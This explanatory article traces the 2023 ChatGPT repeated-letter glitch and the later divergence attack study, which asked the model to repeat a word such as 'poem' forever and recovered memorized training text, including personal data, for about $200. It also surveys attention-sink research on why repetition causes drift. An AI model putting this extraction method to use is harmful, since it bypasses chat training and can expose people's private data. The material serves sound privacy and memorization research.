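# The 2023 ChatGPT repeated-letter glitch and its link to training data extraction

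## What ChatGPT users reported in 2023

Users described the repeated-letter glitch in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in 2023. After a long run of one letter, the chatbot could drift into unrelated text, some of which read like web pages. That November, a research team showed that a similar prompt, asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, made it reproduce exact passages from web text of the kind it had learned from. It is much less clear how much of the text in the users' earlier reports was also copied, or how anyone could tell.

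The best-known case comes from the Reddit user TheChaos7777, who asked ChatGPT to reply with "nothing but the letter A" and repeat it as often as possible. The chatbot wrote A after A, then switched to what looked like a French bulldog breeder's sales page. The text advertised vet-checked, wormed and microchipped puppies with a one-year health guarantee, and promised "the most cutest, best looking, top quality puppies in the world".

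This account of the exchange relies on press reports. The technology site BGR printed the bulldog passage on 26 May in *This bizarre trick broke ChatGPT's computer brain* (2023). A Chinese report published the next day, IT之家's *网友“调戏”ChatGPT* (2023), adds that TheChaos7777 had posted an image of the chat. BGR also quotes an article by Futurism, another technology site, whose staff had tried the trick themselves. So the Reddit post and Futurism's article both appeared by 26 May, though their exact dates are uncertain. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues say in the November study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), that they discovered the flaw on 11 July, more than six weeks later.

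### Tokens, training and memorized text

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that reads and writes text in units called tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), a note on an unrelated fault, explains that the model handles tokens as numbers and chooses among them by random sampling, guided by probabilities. The model writes one token at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far, including its own reply, to calculate how likely each possible next token is, then draws one and adds it to the end. The same prompt can therefore lead to different replies, and one unusual token can change everything that follows.

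The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and longest, the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text containing billions or trillions of tokens. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the top of a dog breeder's page, for example, it will write more of the page. Chat training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, responds in the style of a chatbot and declines some requests. Researchers often call this second stage alignment.

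In pretraining, a model mostly learns general patterns, which are enough for it to write a breeder's page that nobody ever published. But it can also reproduce some passages of its training text word for word, and these are called memorized text. Nasr and colleagues count only runs of at least 50 tokens that match the training text exactly. To choose that length, they checked how much news articles overlapped by accident with a large training set that predated them. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. A shorter match may mean only that the phrase is common, as "up to date shots" surely is among puppy sellers.

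OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training text secret, so outsiders who suspect that a passage came from it can't check directly and must search the public web instead.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Futurism got odd text from several letters, and its writers called D "the real star", as quoted by BGR. After three D's, ChatGPT produced guitar chords and a scrap of lyric about being thrown out to rot, then song recommendations, religious references and something that may have been a muddled protest against the war in Iraq. The chords may have appeared because D is also the name of a chord. A row of D's looks a little like the top of a chord sheet, and a model that continues text by likelihood could well add more chords. If this guess is right, the repeated letter had some influence on where the text drifted.

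Chris Smith, a writer at BGR, could not reproduce the glitch. Smith gave ChatGPT a similar command with Z, A, H and P, and then with a Japanese character. The chatbot slowed down on H but never drifted into unrelated text. Smith thought that results might vary, or that OpenAI might already have fixed the fault.

Five tries are too few to separate those two possibilities. If the trick worked one time in five and each try was independent, the chance of five failures in a row would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. BGR also gives no model version for TheChaos7777's chat or for Smith's, and Smith's command was only similar to the original. When Smith asked ChatGPT how many times it could repeat the letter, it answered that it was restricted by a maximum response length. A chatbot's description of its own limits is weak evidence, but such a limit would matter because a reply could end before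 the point at which other users saw the text change.

Requests to repeat words could also trigger the glitch. An undated flyingpenguin blog post, *Keyword Attacks Break ChatGPT*, passes on a researcher's finding that GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, drifted when asked to repeat certain words 100 times, including "apologize", "slide" and "lite". The suggested prompt included the excuse that the user wanted to copy and paste the words instead of typing them. The output was incoherent and often offensive or religious, which sounds much like the later part of Futurism's D example.

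These reports establish that several people saw similar behavior with more than one letter or word. Nobody in them counted successes and failures over a planned series of tries, so they give no idea how often it happened. BGR mentions one Reddit user's theory that it happened because ChatGPT had instructions to avoid repetition.

### Asking for letters and pasting them in

TheChaos7777, Futurism and Smith all asked ChatGPT to write a letter many times. Other people pasted a long run of repeated letters into the prompt. Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, an article for the file-storage company Dropbox, treat these as two ways to trigger the same fault and note that a single prompt can combine them. Dropbox came across the pasted form in April 2023, about a month before the press covered the Reddit post.

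How much a reader can infer from the output depends on whether the model wrote the repeated letters or the user pasted them in. When the model writes them, it starts by following a clear instruction, and the output shows where it stops. A pasted run of letters contains no instruction, so the whole reply is odd from its first word, and it may be hard to tell whether the model drifted from a task or made one up.

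The fullest informal test of pasted letters is jazzsequence's undated blog post *File under*, which must date from December 2023 or later because it mentions Google's Gemini model. The blogger had heard from a friend that a long string of a's could make ChatGPT output training data, and found by trial and error that a string of a's produced strange replies from GPT-4, but not from GPT-3.5 or Gemini. The letters had to be separated by spaces. With too few, ChatGPT replied that the user seemed to have sent a lot of a's and asked what to do with them, and with too many, the site returned an error. Sometimes the reply was blank.

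Tokenization is a likely reason the spaces had an effect. Breitenbach and Wood note that in the tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the word "accomplishment" is one token with a space before it and three tokens without. A spaced run of a's is probably one repeated token, a space plus "a", while a solid block of the same number of a's probably splits into fewer, longer tokens. If so, the blogger's comparison changed both the token and the number of repeats, and it does not establish which mattered.

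One reply was a line of code of the kind Android programmers use to add Google software to an app. Several contained fragments that looked like internal formatting codes. The longer passages were a numbered list of tips on data visualization, a short essay on the "Face with Tears of Joy" emoji that closed with "In conclusion", a list of the benefits of hobbies and a paragraph on debt securities. Much of this reads like ChatGPT's ordinary answers and is very different from the bulldog page, with its text in capitals and its "most cutest". Perhaps repeated letters in the prompt lead to a different kind of text than repeated letters in the reply, or perhaps GPT-4 drifted differently from whatever model TheChaos7777 was using. The examples are too few, and from too many different months, to show which explanation is right.

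jazzsequence also did something that the other users seem not to have done, and ran an exact-phrase Google search on words from one of the outputs. It found nothing. The blogger was left unsure whether the text was training data, the AI "talking to itself", or material drawn from AI-written text elsewhere.

According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers used the same method in 2021 to study GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They prompted it with snippets of web text and checked its output by hand with Google searches. They verified only about 600 memorized sequences, but thought the true number was probably much larger because checking was so slow. A long exact match is good evidence of copying, but a failed search is much weaker evidence against it. Google may never have indexed the page, the page may have disappeared since the model was trained, and a single changed word makes an exact-phrase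 search fail. In this case, the blogger had searched for only one phrase from one output.

### Copied, invented or leaked

Users who saw ChatGPT drift from repeated letters into other text offered three explanations: it was copying web pages, inventing text in a familiar style, or showing them other users' chats.

The evidence for copying was mostly that the text looked copied. The flyingpenguin blogger posted a screenshot of drifted text, captioned it as training material from right-wing conspiracies, and concluded that OpenAI must have trained its model on such content. That may well be true, since a model needs examples of a style in its training data to write in it. But it does not show that the passage in the screenshot existed outside the chat, and the blogger traced no source for it.

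A language model builds each reply from likely tokens, and most replies are not copies of anything. A base model that has seen thousands of pet advertisements can write a new one with all the usual phrases and bad grammar. The details that made the bulldog text so convincing, such as the congenital health guarantee and the puppies raised with "love & kisses", therefore do little to show whether it was copied or invented. Futurism's D text contains the string "Cgpcyclic", which is neither a chord nor a word and perhaps suggests invention. But the string appears right where the text drifts, and the lyric that follows could still come from a real song, though BGR does not name one.

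The suspicion that ChatGPT was showing people replies meant for other users goes back to a report that involved no repeated letters. tane.dev's *I Think I Found a Privacy Exploit in ChatGPT* (2023) describes a bug in a programmer's home-made software that was sending ChatGPT empty prompts. ChatGPT answered every one, so the programmer built a bot that sent an empty prompt every hour and posted the reply on the social network Mastodon. One reply argued that South Korea should not ban tattoos. Another began "Yes, it's possible and actually quite common" and went on to discuss attraction to fictional characters. The replies read like answers to somebody else's questions, and the programmer came to believe that many were meant for other users, but allowed that they might be invented or might be training data. The post was online by 14 April, when the web developer Bjarnason (2023) linked to it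 in a short note with the same title as further evidence of OpenAI's privacy problems.

The idea was reasonable at the time, because a fault in ChatGPT's temporary storage system had let some users see the titles of other people's chats in March 2023, a few weeks before the programmer's post. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* lists the repairs, including a check that stored data matches the user who requests it.

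But the model could have produced these answers without drawing on another user's conversation. Given an empty prompt, a model still assigns probabilities to a first token and can continue from the one it draws. Chat training makes the resulting text likely to be an answer. The tattoo reply opens by giving the opinion of "an AI language model". The programmer matched none of the replies to a real person's conversation, and the samples in the post cover such general subjects that a match would be hard to recognize.

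A case from two years later shows how persuasive invented text can be. In May 2025 the security researcher requilence (2025) reported that one of OpenAI's speech-transcription models was returning other users' chats. Audio files near the 1,500-second limit produced fluent replies on unrelated subjects in several languages. One was a detailed financial analysis of a Kazakh company, with calculated ratios and Cyrillic headings. The researcher asked ChatGPT for the same analysis with web search turned off, got a reply that its training data contained no such figures, and took this as proof that the original came from a real customer's session.

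OpenAI replied in July that overlong audio was being cut down to an empty query, and that the text was "solely a creation of the model". The company had an obvious interest in that answer, but requilence found support for it in the report itself. Most of the figures were suspiciously round, such as 17,000,000 and 25,000,000, and they did not agree with public filings. The researcher withdrew the claim and apologized. OpenAI's explanation does not depend on audio, and it fits the 2023 bot just as well. It fits TheChaos7777's case less well, because that prompt was not empty and the bulldog text does not read like an answer to anyone.

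### What a screenshot can show

Most of the 2023 evidence consists of screenshots and passages copied from them. A genuine screenshot shows what ChatGPT wrote, but it may leave out earlier messages that influenced the reply. Screenshots are also easy to forge, though wholesale forgery is unlikely here because so many people saw similar behavior. A bigger problem is that users post the strangest output they get, so a collection of screenshots is a poor guide to what drifted text is usually like.

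Even a complete record of a chat would not show whether the model had copied a passage, because that depends on whether the same words exist somewhere else. Reading the passage more carefully does not help much. Nasr and colleagues say they did not realize the model was reproducing training data when they first found the flaw, and that several independent researchers who found the same trick in early August missed this too. They later proved that some of the text produced after the model stopped repeating was copied, but they tested only output they had collected themselves.

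The bulldog passage could be checked in the same way. BGR's version is about sixty words long, with an ellipsis in the middle that may mark a cut, and it would pass the 50-token test if a single page contained all of it. BGR wrote only that the passage appeared to come from a breeder's website. Neither BGR nor IT之家 names a breeder or a page, and there is no known match.

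## The experiment that checked ChatGPT's text against the web

On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was working on attacks for an unrelated paper when ChatGPT gave strange output in response to a prompt containing the words "and then say poem poem poem". On 31 July Nasr's team first analysed the output and found that long stretches of it also appeared in The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models.

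The bulldog chat on Reddit is older and shows the same kind of behavior. Nasr and colleagues present their discovery as their own and do not cite the Reddit post, though they credit the people who found the trick in early August, with a link to a tweet by nostalgebraist.

The team also remarked that, as far as it could tell, nobody had noticed before how often ChatGPT emits training data. BGR suspected something of the kind in May, as did the flyingpenguin blogger in an undated post, but Breitenbach and Wood recall that Dropbox's researchers at first took the odd replies they got for hallucinations, meaning text the model had made up. None of these people matched a passage to a source or measured how often ChatGPT emitted training data. The team's remark is fair if it refers to the measurement, but Reddit users had publicly shown the behavior first.

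### The prompt

The usual way to extract memorized text from a base model is to give it a few words from the web and let it continue. This works badly on a chatbot. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to write the fragment "glthumb|350" and continue, it copied the fragment and then offered to help. When they gave it the start of a passage about the BBC that it had memorized, it replied that the information was incomplete.

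Repetition got around this. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando et al., 2025), the conference version of the study, gives the prompt as an instruction to repeat a word forever, followed by fifty copies of "poem". The prompt combines the two methods that users had tried, asking for repetition and pasting in repeated text. ChatGPT wrote "poem" several hundred more times and then began writing something else.

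The researchers use the term "divergence" for when the model first does the repetitive task correctly, then stops and writes other text. In a divergence attack, someone deliberately causes this many times and searches the output for memorized text. The prompt did not need the word "forever", and the model often diverged after fewer than 200 repeats. The team sent its prompts to gpt-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's paid API for developers.

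### The reference corpus

OpenAI's training data is secret, so the team combined four public datasets made for training language models as a substitute: The Pile (400 GB), RefinedWeb (1,080 GB), RedPajama (2,240 GB) and Dolma (5,600 GB). The combined reference corpus is about 9 terabytes, mostly text from the public web.

The team searched the 9 terabytes of text with a suffix array, because scanning all of it for every passage would have taken far too long. A suffix array is an index that lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted entries are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. If "nan" occurs anywhere in the word, some entry begins with it, and because the entries are in order, a computer can find it by repeatedly halving the list. Nine trillion characters would need only about 43 halvings. The index filled 45 terabytes,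 so the team split it into 32 parts that would each fit in memory. The whole job took three weeks on one large machine.

The team then applied its 50-token rule, which requires an exact match of about 38 words. The researchers also excluded lists of numbers and runs of blank space, which can match by chance at any length. They admit that 50 is "somewhat arbitrary", but when they tried other lengths, the same models still memorized the most.

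A match shows that the words were on the web, and a model is very unlikely to produce the same 50 tokens in the same order without having been trained on some copy of them. The match does not prove that OpenAI trained on that particular page. A failure to match, like a failed Google search, is much weaker evidence, so the counts are minimums.

### How much of the output was copied

The team first measured how much memorized text ChatGPT produced under ordinary prompting. It asked ChatGPT to continue random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and collected 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02% of those tokens belonged to a 50-token match. The same kind of test on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model trained to follow instructions but not to chat, found 0.85%, about 40 times as much. Either ChatGPT had memorized far less than the other model, or chat training was keeping it from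 reproducing what it had memorized.

The divergence attack showed that chat training was hiding ChatGPT's memorization of training data. The attack raised the rate of memorized output about 150 times, which works out to an increase from 0.02% to 3%. Another comparison in the conference version of the paper works out to 2.9%, and the team's most effective setup passed 5%.

Roughly 97% of the tokens had no match in the corpus. Some of that text was surely copied from pages that the corpus lacks. The total may also include the repeated words before the drift, in which case a higher share of the drifted text alone would match. But the experiment does not support treating everything ChatGPT writes after it stops repeating as training data. Nasr and colleagues call most of it nonsensical and say that a small fraction is copied.

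One long run with the word "book" shows how the two kinds of text can mix. ChatGPT began producing what looks like a book blog, with reviews of children's fantasy novels. A long list of one author's works matches the corpus and is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The phrase "I mean, it was dark, but" also appears in the corpus, but it is only ten tokens long and anyone might have written it. Elsewhere in the run, a heroine is torn "between Fowler and a soldier named Fowler", an error unlikely to appear in a published book. A reader with only a screenshot could spot that error but would have trouble telling which other passages were copied.

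### What the copied text contained

The team extracted more than 10,000 unique passages for about $200 in fees. The conference version gives 27,171 for the same amount. Its introduction still has "more than 10,000", so the larger number may be a fuller count of the same output, but the reason for the change is unclear. Both totals include some near-duplicates. For example, four of the hundred longest examples contain the same text about the silent-film actor Harry Carey.

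The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long, and several hundred passages were longer than 1,000. The team also found all of Poe's "The Raven", the abstract of a paper in *Nature*, pieces of JavaScript and an exact bitcoin address. The address is especially good evidence of memorization, because it is a random string that a model could hardly have guessed.

The researchers checked 15,000 outputs for names, phone numbers, addresses and other personal details, then looked up each detail in the corpus. They found memorized personal data in 16.9% of the outputs. This count is separate from the 3% and uses a different test, because details such as email addresses are much shorter than 50 tokens. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data, 14.2% had none that the team could confirm. Some of those details were presumably invented, so a plausible phone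 number in a screenshot does not prove copying.

Repeating "company" yielded over 164 times as much memorized text as repeating "know", partly because some words caused divergence less often and partly because less of what followed them was copied. The word also influenced the subject of the text, with "book" and "poem" leading to novels and verse, and obscene words leading to more obscene text. This makes it a little more likely that Futurism's row of D's led to guitar chords because D is the name of a chord.

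The team tested single letters among other tokens, so the experiment covers something very close to the original glitch. A chart in the conference version appears to rank about a hundred tokens by how much copied text they produced. The letters "b" and "j" are near the top, "a" and "d" are in the upper third, and "poem" is only around the middle. The letters "z" and "h" are near the bottom, and Chris Smith of BGR had failed with both. That could easily be a coincidence, since Smith also failed with A, and a capital letter is a different token from a small one. Still, the chart is the best evidence that repeating a single letter could make ChatGPT copy from the web.

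### Checking by hand

To find out how much the corpus missed, the team checked 494 outputs by hand, searching Google for them in 50-token pieces. They found 150 (30%) on the web, compared with 70 (14%) in the corpus. Part of the gap must be because the web is much larger than the corpus. But the hand check also accepted text that was "nearly verbatim", so some of the extra matches may come from this looser rule.

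The 3% is a share of tokens and the 30% is a share of outputs, so this result does not mean that 30% of all drifted text is copied. The paper's list of contributions also describes the searched strings as "potentially memorized", which suggests that they were not a random sample. The useful result is that a wider search with a looser rule found about twice as many copies.

The researchers also tried to identify copied text without looking it up. Their score compares how predictable a passage is to the model with how much zlib, a compression program, can shrink it. Text that the model predicts easily but zlib can't shrink much is likely to be memorized, because simple repetition doesn't explain its predictability. Nasr and colleagues say the score identifies memorized text with high precision, but the precision they report is just above 30% by web search and 15% by corpus search, almost the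 same as the shares among all 494 outputs. On those numbers, the score would have been little help to a user who wanted to know whether one strange passage was real.

### Measured and extrapolated amounts

The team extracted over 10,000 passages, but some of the most quoted claims about the study concern text that nobody has extracted. Over 93% of the memorized strings appeared only once in the output, and only 0.05% appeared ten times or more. Because so few strings repeated, the model must have memorized many more that the team did not extract.

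The researchers used Good–Turing estimation, which ecologists also use to estimate how many species they have yet to see, to estimate how likely the model was to emit new memorized text. If a model has emitted N memorized strings, and N₁ of them have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next memorized string will be new is about N₁/N. By simulating many more draws, the researchers estimated a minimum of 1.5 million unique memorized 50-token sequences.

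They advise against relying on that figure. With GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, the method gave a stable estimate only after they had collected 500 million examples, and they had less than a thousandth as many from ChatGPT. Their larger estimate assumes that ChatGPT would keep producing new text along roughly the same curve as GPT-Neo. That would give hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text, which is a reasonable guess at the scale. The number of separate passages may be much smaller, because sequences can overlap and a passage of 60 tokens contains 11 of them.

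The team also estimated how corpus size affects the number of matches. With only 200 gigabytes of their corpus, they would have found slightly under 20% of the matches, and they calculated that doubling the full corpus might add another 20%. This assumes that the new text would be similar to the old. The kind of text clearly matters, because RefinedWeb produced fewer matches than The Pile despite being more than twice its size.

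### Passages ChatGPT would not complete

The researchers used the text they now knew ChatGPT had memorized to check a standard test for memorization, in which an auditor gives a model the beginning of a training passage and sees whether it produces the rest. They gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest passages.

ChatGPT completed 3.5% of the passages exactly and came within about five tokens on another 4%, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75% of them exactly. Both models could reproduce the same text despite different later training, which suggests that they learned it in pretraining. The passages were unusually long, so the 75% is not an estimate of how much of its training data gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct can reproduce in general.

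An auditor who ran this test on the finished chatbot would have missed more than nine in ten of the passages it could reproduce. Chat training had changed how the model responded to ordinary prompts, but an unusual prompt could still extract the memorized text. The team concluded that auditors should test base models as well as finished products. Outsiders couldn't do so here because OpenAI had not released the base model.

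### Other models

Most models that diverge copy far less than ChatGPT did. The conference version covers 12 open models. All of them diverged, but at very different rates, such as 32.3% of the time for OPT 1.3B and 85.3% for Pythia 1.4B. Pythia went on to copy in less than 0.05% of cases. The attack did not work on GPT-4, so the odd replies that jazzsequence got from that model may not have involved memorized text.

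Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts. Only 0.35% of the tokens in those diverged replies were copied, and they came from 23 documents. The test cost $113, or almost $5 per document, while each passage from ChatGPT had cost a cent or two at most. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a later generation of the model, repeated the test and found that roughly 0.2% of the diverged text was memorized. *Retracing the Past* (2025), a study of how copying differs from other kinds of drift, reported that 78% of queries in one test caused divergence. It also found that asking for repetition was an unreliable method and that the text that followed was not always memorized.

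A chatbot can therefore drift into unrelated text without copying its training data, so a report that one started rambling is weak evidence of copying. The 2023 version of ChatGPT was unusual in how often it did both.

### The bulldog page under the 50-token rule

In BGR's version of the bulldog passage, the part before the ellipsis has about 41 words and a lot of punctuation, which also counts toward the number of tokens. That part should therefore be long enough to pass on its own, even if someone cut out the middle.

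The overall rate of 3% is weak evidence that the passage was invented, because Reddit users did not pick the text at random and it uses the kind of phrases that breeders repeat from site to site. In their tests on open models, Nasr and colleagues found that text with many copies in the training data was easier to extract.

To find out whether the passage was copied, someone would have to search for the exact wording of the original screenshot in the reference corpus and in archived copies of breeders' websites. A 50-token match on a page from before the model's training would be very strong evidence of copying, but a match on a page from after May 2023 would not, because the page's owner could have taken the words from the news. The search might also find half of the passage on one site and half on another, since ChatGPT sometimes joined two memorized texts, such as a pair of software licenses.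 A puppy advertisement joined this way could fail the 50-token rule even if every phrase in it was copied. If the search found no page, only OpenAI could investigate further, by searching the training data.

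## Why repeating one token makes a model drift

Even a match for the bulldog text would not explain why a row of A's led to it. BGR's article included a Reddit theory that ChatGPT had instructions to avoid repetition. A more technical version of this theory involves a repetition penalty, which makes a token less likely after the model has written it. Many language models can run with one. In *When you get bored*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user suggested that the penalty stops the model from writing the token again, leaving it with no other context to guide it.

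### The repetition penalty

Before a model draws its next token, it gives every possible token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, gives this rule for adjusting the scores:

new score = old score − (c × frequency penalty) − (presence penalty, if c is above 0)

Here c is the number of times the model has already sampled that token. The presence penalty is deducted only once, so it can't explain a change that comes after hundreds of repeats. The frequency penalty grows with each repeat. OpenAI's guide recommends penalty coefficients of about 0.1 to 1 to reduce repetition somewhat, and up to 2 to suppress it strongly.

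If the letter A starts 15 points ahead of its nearest rival and the frequency penalty is 0.1, the lead is gone after 150 A's. After 200, A is 5 points behind. Each point changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7, so the rival is now about 148 times as likely. The model would write A's for a long time and then stop quite suddenly, much as users described.

A frequency penalty can hardly have caused the drift that Nasr and colleagues measured in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which they used because OpenAI did not publish token probabilities for the chat model. After about 250 repeats of a one-token word, the chance that the model would write it again fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, the chance stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats. A penalty should have affected these longer words at the same rate, because each of their tokens appears as often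 as the word itself. Even a penalty of only 0.01 would have lowered each token's score by 30 points after 3,000 repeats.

The chat model showed the same pattern. When the team asked it to repeat a word made of several tokens, it never diverged. It either kept repeating the word or replied that doing so would not be productive. Breitenbach and Wood's later results with two-token strings complicate this finding.

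The penalty theory also does not easily explain why pasted letters produced strange replies. OpenAI's formula counts only tokens that the model has sampled, so letters in the user's prompt should not incur a penalty. This also weakens one test of the theory. A user in the forum thread entered "banana" many times with one of the penalties set to 2 and saw no rambling, but if the bananas were all in the prompt, the penalty would not have counted them.

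OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's settings, so a penalty may have contributed to TheChaos7777's result. A penalty can't be the only cause, because it doesn't explain why the number of tokens in a word matters so much. Open models also drift, and repetition changes their internal calculations before they produce the final scores that a penalty would adjust.

### Imitating the start of a document

Nasr and colleagues suggested that repeating a token imitates a marker used in pretraining. Developers usually join several documents into one long training example, with a special token at each boundary. Text before the boundary doesn't help predict what follows, so the model learns to ignore it. OpenAI prevents users from putting this marker in a prompt, but a long run of one token might have a similar effect. ChatGPT would then ignore the user's request and begin a new document, such as a breeder's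 sales page.

The team looked for this effect in LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta. At each position in a text, the model's last attention layer calculates a list of numbers called a query, which influences what information the layer collects from the text so far. The researchers gave LLaMA one token repeated many times and compared the query at each repeat with the query for LLaMA's start-of-text marker. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two queries point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity rose rapidly as the repeats continued, but not in ordinary text that the model had generated.

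This is suggestive, but it is a correlation in one model. LLaMA 7B emitted no training data when it drifted, so even if repetition makes a model start afresh, that is not enough to make it copy training data. The measurement also doesn't explain why a run of "poem" would resemble a start marker.

### How a model recognizes the first token

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2025) proposed an explanation based on attention, the process by which a model collects information from earlier text. For each token, the model assigns weights to that token and all the tokens before it, then blends their information in those proportions. It does this in many parallel units, called heads, in every layer.

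A head's attention weights always add up to 100%, even when the head has nothing useful to collect. Models tend to put the surplus on the first token, regardless of that token's meaning, and researchers call a token that receives this surplus an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. Attention sinks seem to help models write fluently.

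To use the first token in this way, a model has to recognize it. Yona and colleagues found that heads in the first layer of LLaMA-2 tend to attend to tokens that differ from the current one. Because a model can't look ahead, the first token can attend only to itself. The result contains only that token's own information, and this acts as a mark. In the next layer, a few neurons (small units of calculation) respond to the mark by adding very large values to the token's internal representation. Those values attract attention in later layers.

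The first layer therefore detects a token that stands alone, but a long run of one token can produce the same result. Almost everything the 500th "poem" can attend to is another "poem", and blending hundreds of copies of the same information gives the same result as a single copy. The model therefore marks the 500th "poem" as if it were the first token and turns it into an attention sink too. Yona and colleagues argue that these false sinks disrupt the model's normal processing and cause it to drift.

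They also prove that as a token is repeated more times after a fixed prompt, the model's representation of the last repeat approaches the one it would have if that token were the entire text. The theorem applies to models that use position only when they calculate attention weights, as LLaMA does. For a model with one layer, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of repeats.

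In a simplified case where every token gets equal attention, a 10-token prompt gets 10/60 of the weight, or about 17%, after 50 repeats. After 500 repeats it gets 10/510, or about 2%, and after 5,000 it gets about 0.2%. The user's instruction is still there, but it has less and less influence on the result.

Attention in real models is not equal, and the theorem does not give how many repeats will make a model drift. Yona and colleagues put the number of repeats needed to create false sinks at 450 for LLaMA-1, 1,000 for LLaMA-2, 1,200 for Mistral 7B and 4,000 for Llama 3 8B. ChatGPT often diverged after fewer than 200. It may have been more sensitive than these models, but that is hard to check from outside OpenAI. Futurism's three D's would be far too few to create false sinks, though BGR may have printed only the end of a longer row.

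The theorem also implies a slightly different fresh start from the one Nasr and colleagues proposed. The last "book" in a long run comes to resemble a text that consists only of "book", which hints at a subject in a way that a start marker would not. That hint may be why the repeated word influenced what ChatGPT wrote next.

### Words and spaced letters

The same mechanism probably explains why words of two or three tokens are so stable. In a run of a two-token word, half the tokens differ from the current one no matter how long the run becomes, so the blend never matches what a token would produce alone. This can't be a strict rule, because Yona and colleagues found that some combinations of different tokens also create false sinks. A filter for repeated tokens would therefore not remove the underlying vulnerability.

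Tokenization may also explain why jazzsequence had to put spaces between the a's. If the tokenizer merged unspaced a's in groups of eight, 800 of them would become 100 tokens instead of 800, perhaps too few to cause drift. This is an inference from how tokenizers and open models work, since the blogger did not report how GPT-4 split the letters.

### Switching off the neurons

Yona and colleagues tested their account by switching off the neurons they thought were responsible. They gave LLaMA-2 1,200 repeats of tokens from the phrase "Another one bites the dust" and set the output of a sink neuron to zero. This shrank the unusually large values for both the repeated tokens and the true first token. Similar tests worked on LLaMA-1, Llama 3 and Mistral. These results are good evidence that the same neurons produce the large values in both cases, and much stronger evidence than a correlation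 would be. They are less direct evidence that the large values cause the drift.

The proposed repair leaves the first token alone, because the model needs its real attention sink. For every other token, it holds the sink neuron at a normal level, based on its level at the second token. Yona and colleagues illustrate the benefit with examples, including two prompts for LLaMA-1, but do not report how often the models drifted before and after the repair.

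They did measure its effect on knowledge and reasoning, using five standard tests. LLaMA-2's scores changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 percentage points. LLaMA-1 lost 1.83 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and barely changed on the other four. Mistral lost between 0.48 and 1.11 points on every test. The researchers call these changes negligible, which is reasonable for LLaMA-2, but Mistral's losses on all five tests suggest a small but real decline.

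Repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create attention sinks in LLaMA-2, although the theorem applies to every token. Those tokens may need more repetitions, or something else may be preventing the sinks from forming. Yona and colleagues also say that, of the models they studied, only LLaMA-2 showed this first-layer behavior, even though all of the models had sink neurons.

### Evidence since March 2025

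Later research supports the central idea that a model can process repeated tokens as if each were the first token. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) took ordinary passages and forced the 16th token to attend only to itself. They measured the share of heads in which that token received more than 30% of the attention on average. In Llama 2 7B, the share rose from 0.7% to 84%. It also rose in the other four models, though only from about 4% to 15% in Mistral.

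The researchers also tested runs of 64 identical tokens with nothing before them. In Llama 3.2 3B, every position developed the very large values normally found at the first token. When they put one different token at the first, second or third position, the effect faded at the positions after it. Three of the five models behaved this way consistently, while the effect was weaker and less predictable in Mistral and Pythia.

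One different token among 64 was enough to suppress the effect, even though equal attention would give it less than 2% of the weight at the end of the run, about the same as the prompt in the 500-repeat example. Models evidently give a token that differs from the rest much more than an equal share of attention, which helps to explain why a run that follows a real prompt may need hundreds or thousands of repeats.

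*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports a similar result in two other models, Qwen3-4B and BLOOM. When a token was repeated, the internal measurements became nearly uniform across the text, and every position behaved like an attention sink.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) complicates this account. It confirmed that early layers in Llama and Qwen models add extreme values to a few tokens, but it also found that changing a model's design could remove those values and leave the attention sinks in place. The two usually occur together, but the link between them depends on the model's design.

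*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) raises a bigger difficulty for applying the account to ChatGPT. GPT-2 adds position information directly to each token, and its attention sink depends partly on that information. The theorem does not cover such models. The study concludes that attention sinks are "not governed by a single universal mechanism". OpenAI also built GPT-2, so ChatGPT might have handled position more like GPT-2 than like LLaMA.

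Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found no collapse of attention when Llama and Qwen models miscounted repeated words. This result does not really count against the drift, because the attention measurements used lists of only ten words, far shorter than the runs that create false sinks in Yona and colleagues' tests.

### Why some of the new text is memorized

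Even a complete explanation of the drift would not explain the copying. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that how attention sinks lead to training data leakage "remains unclear". Their example of leakage is weak and would fail the 50-token test. After 50 repeats of "as", the open model Pythia-12b wrote a short explanation of 3D printing that resembled a page in its training data. Both described slicing a digital model into layers, but they used different words, and almost any introduction to 3D printing would describe the same step.

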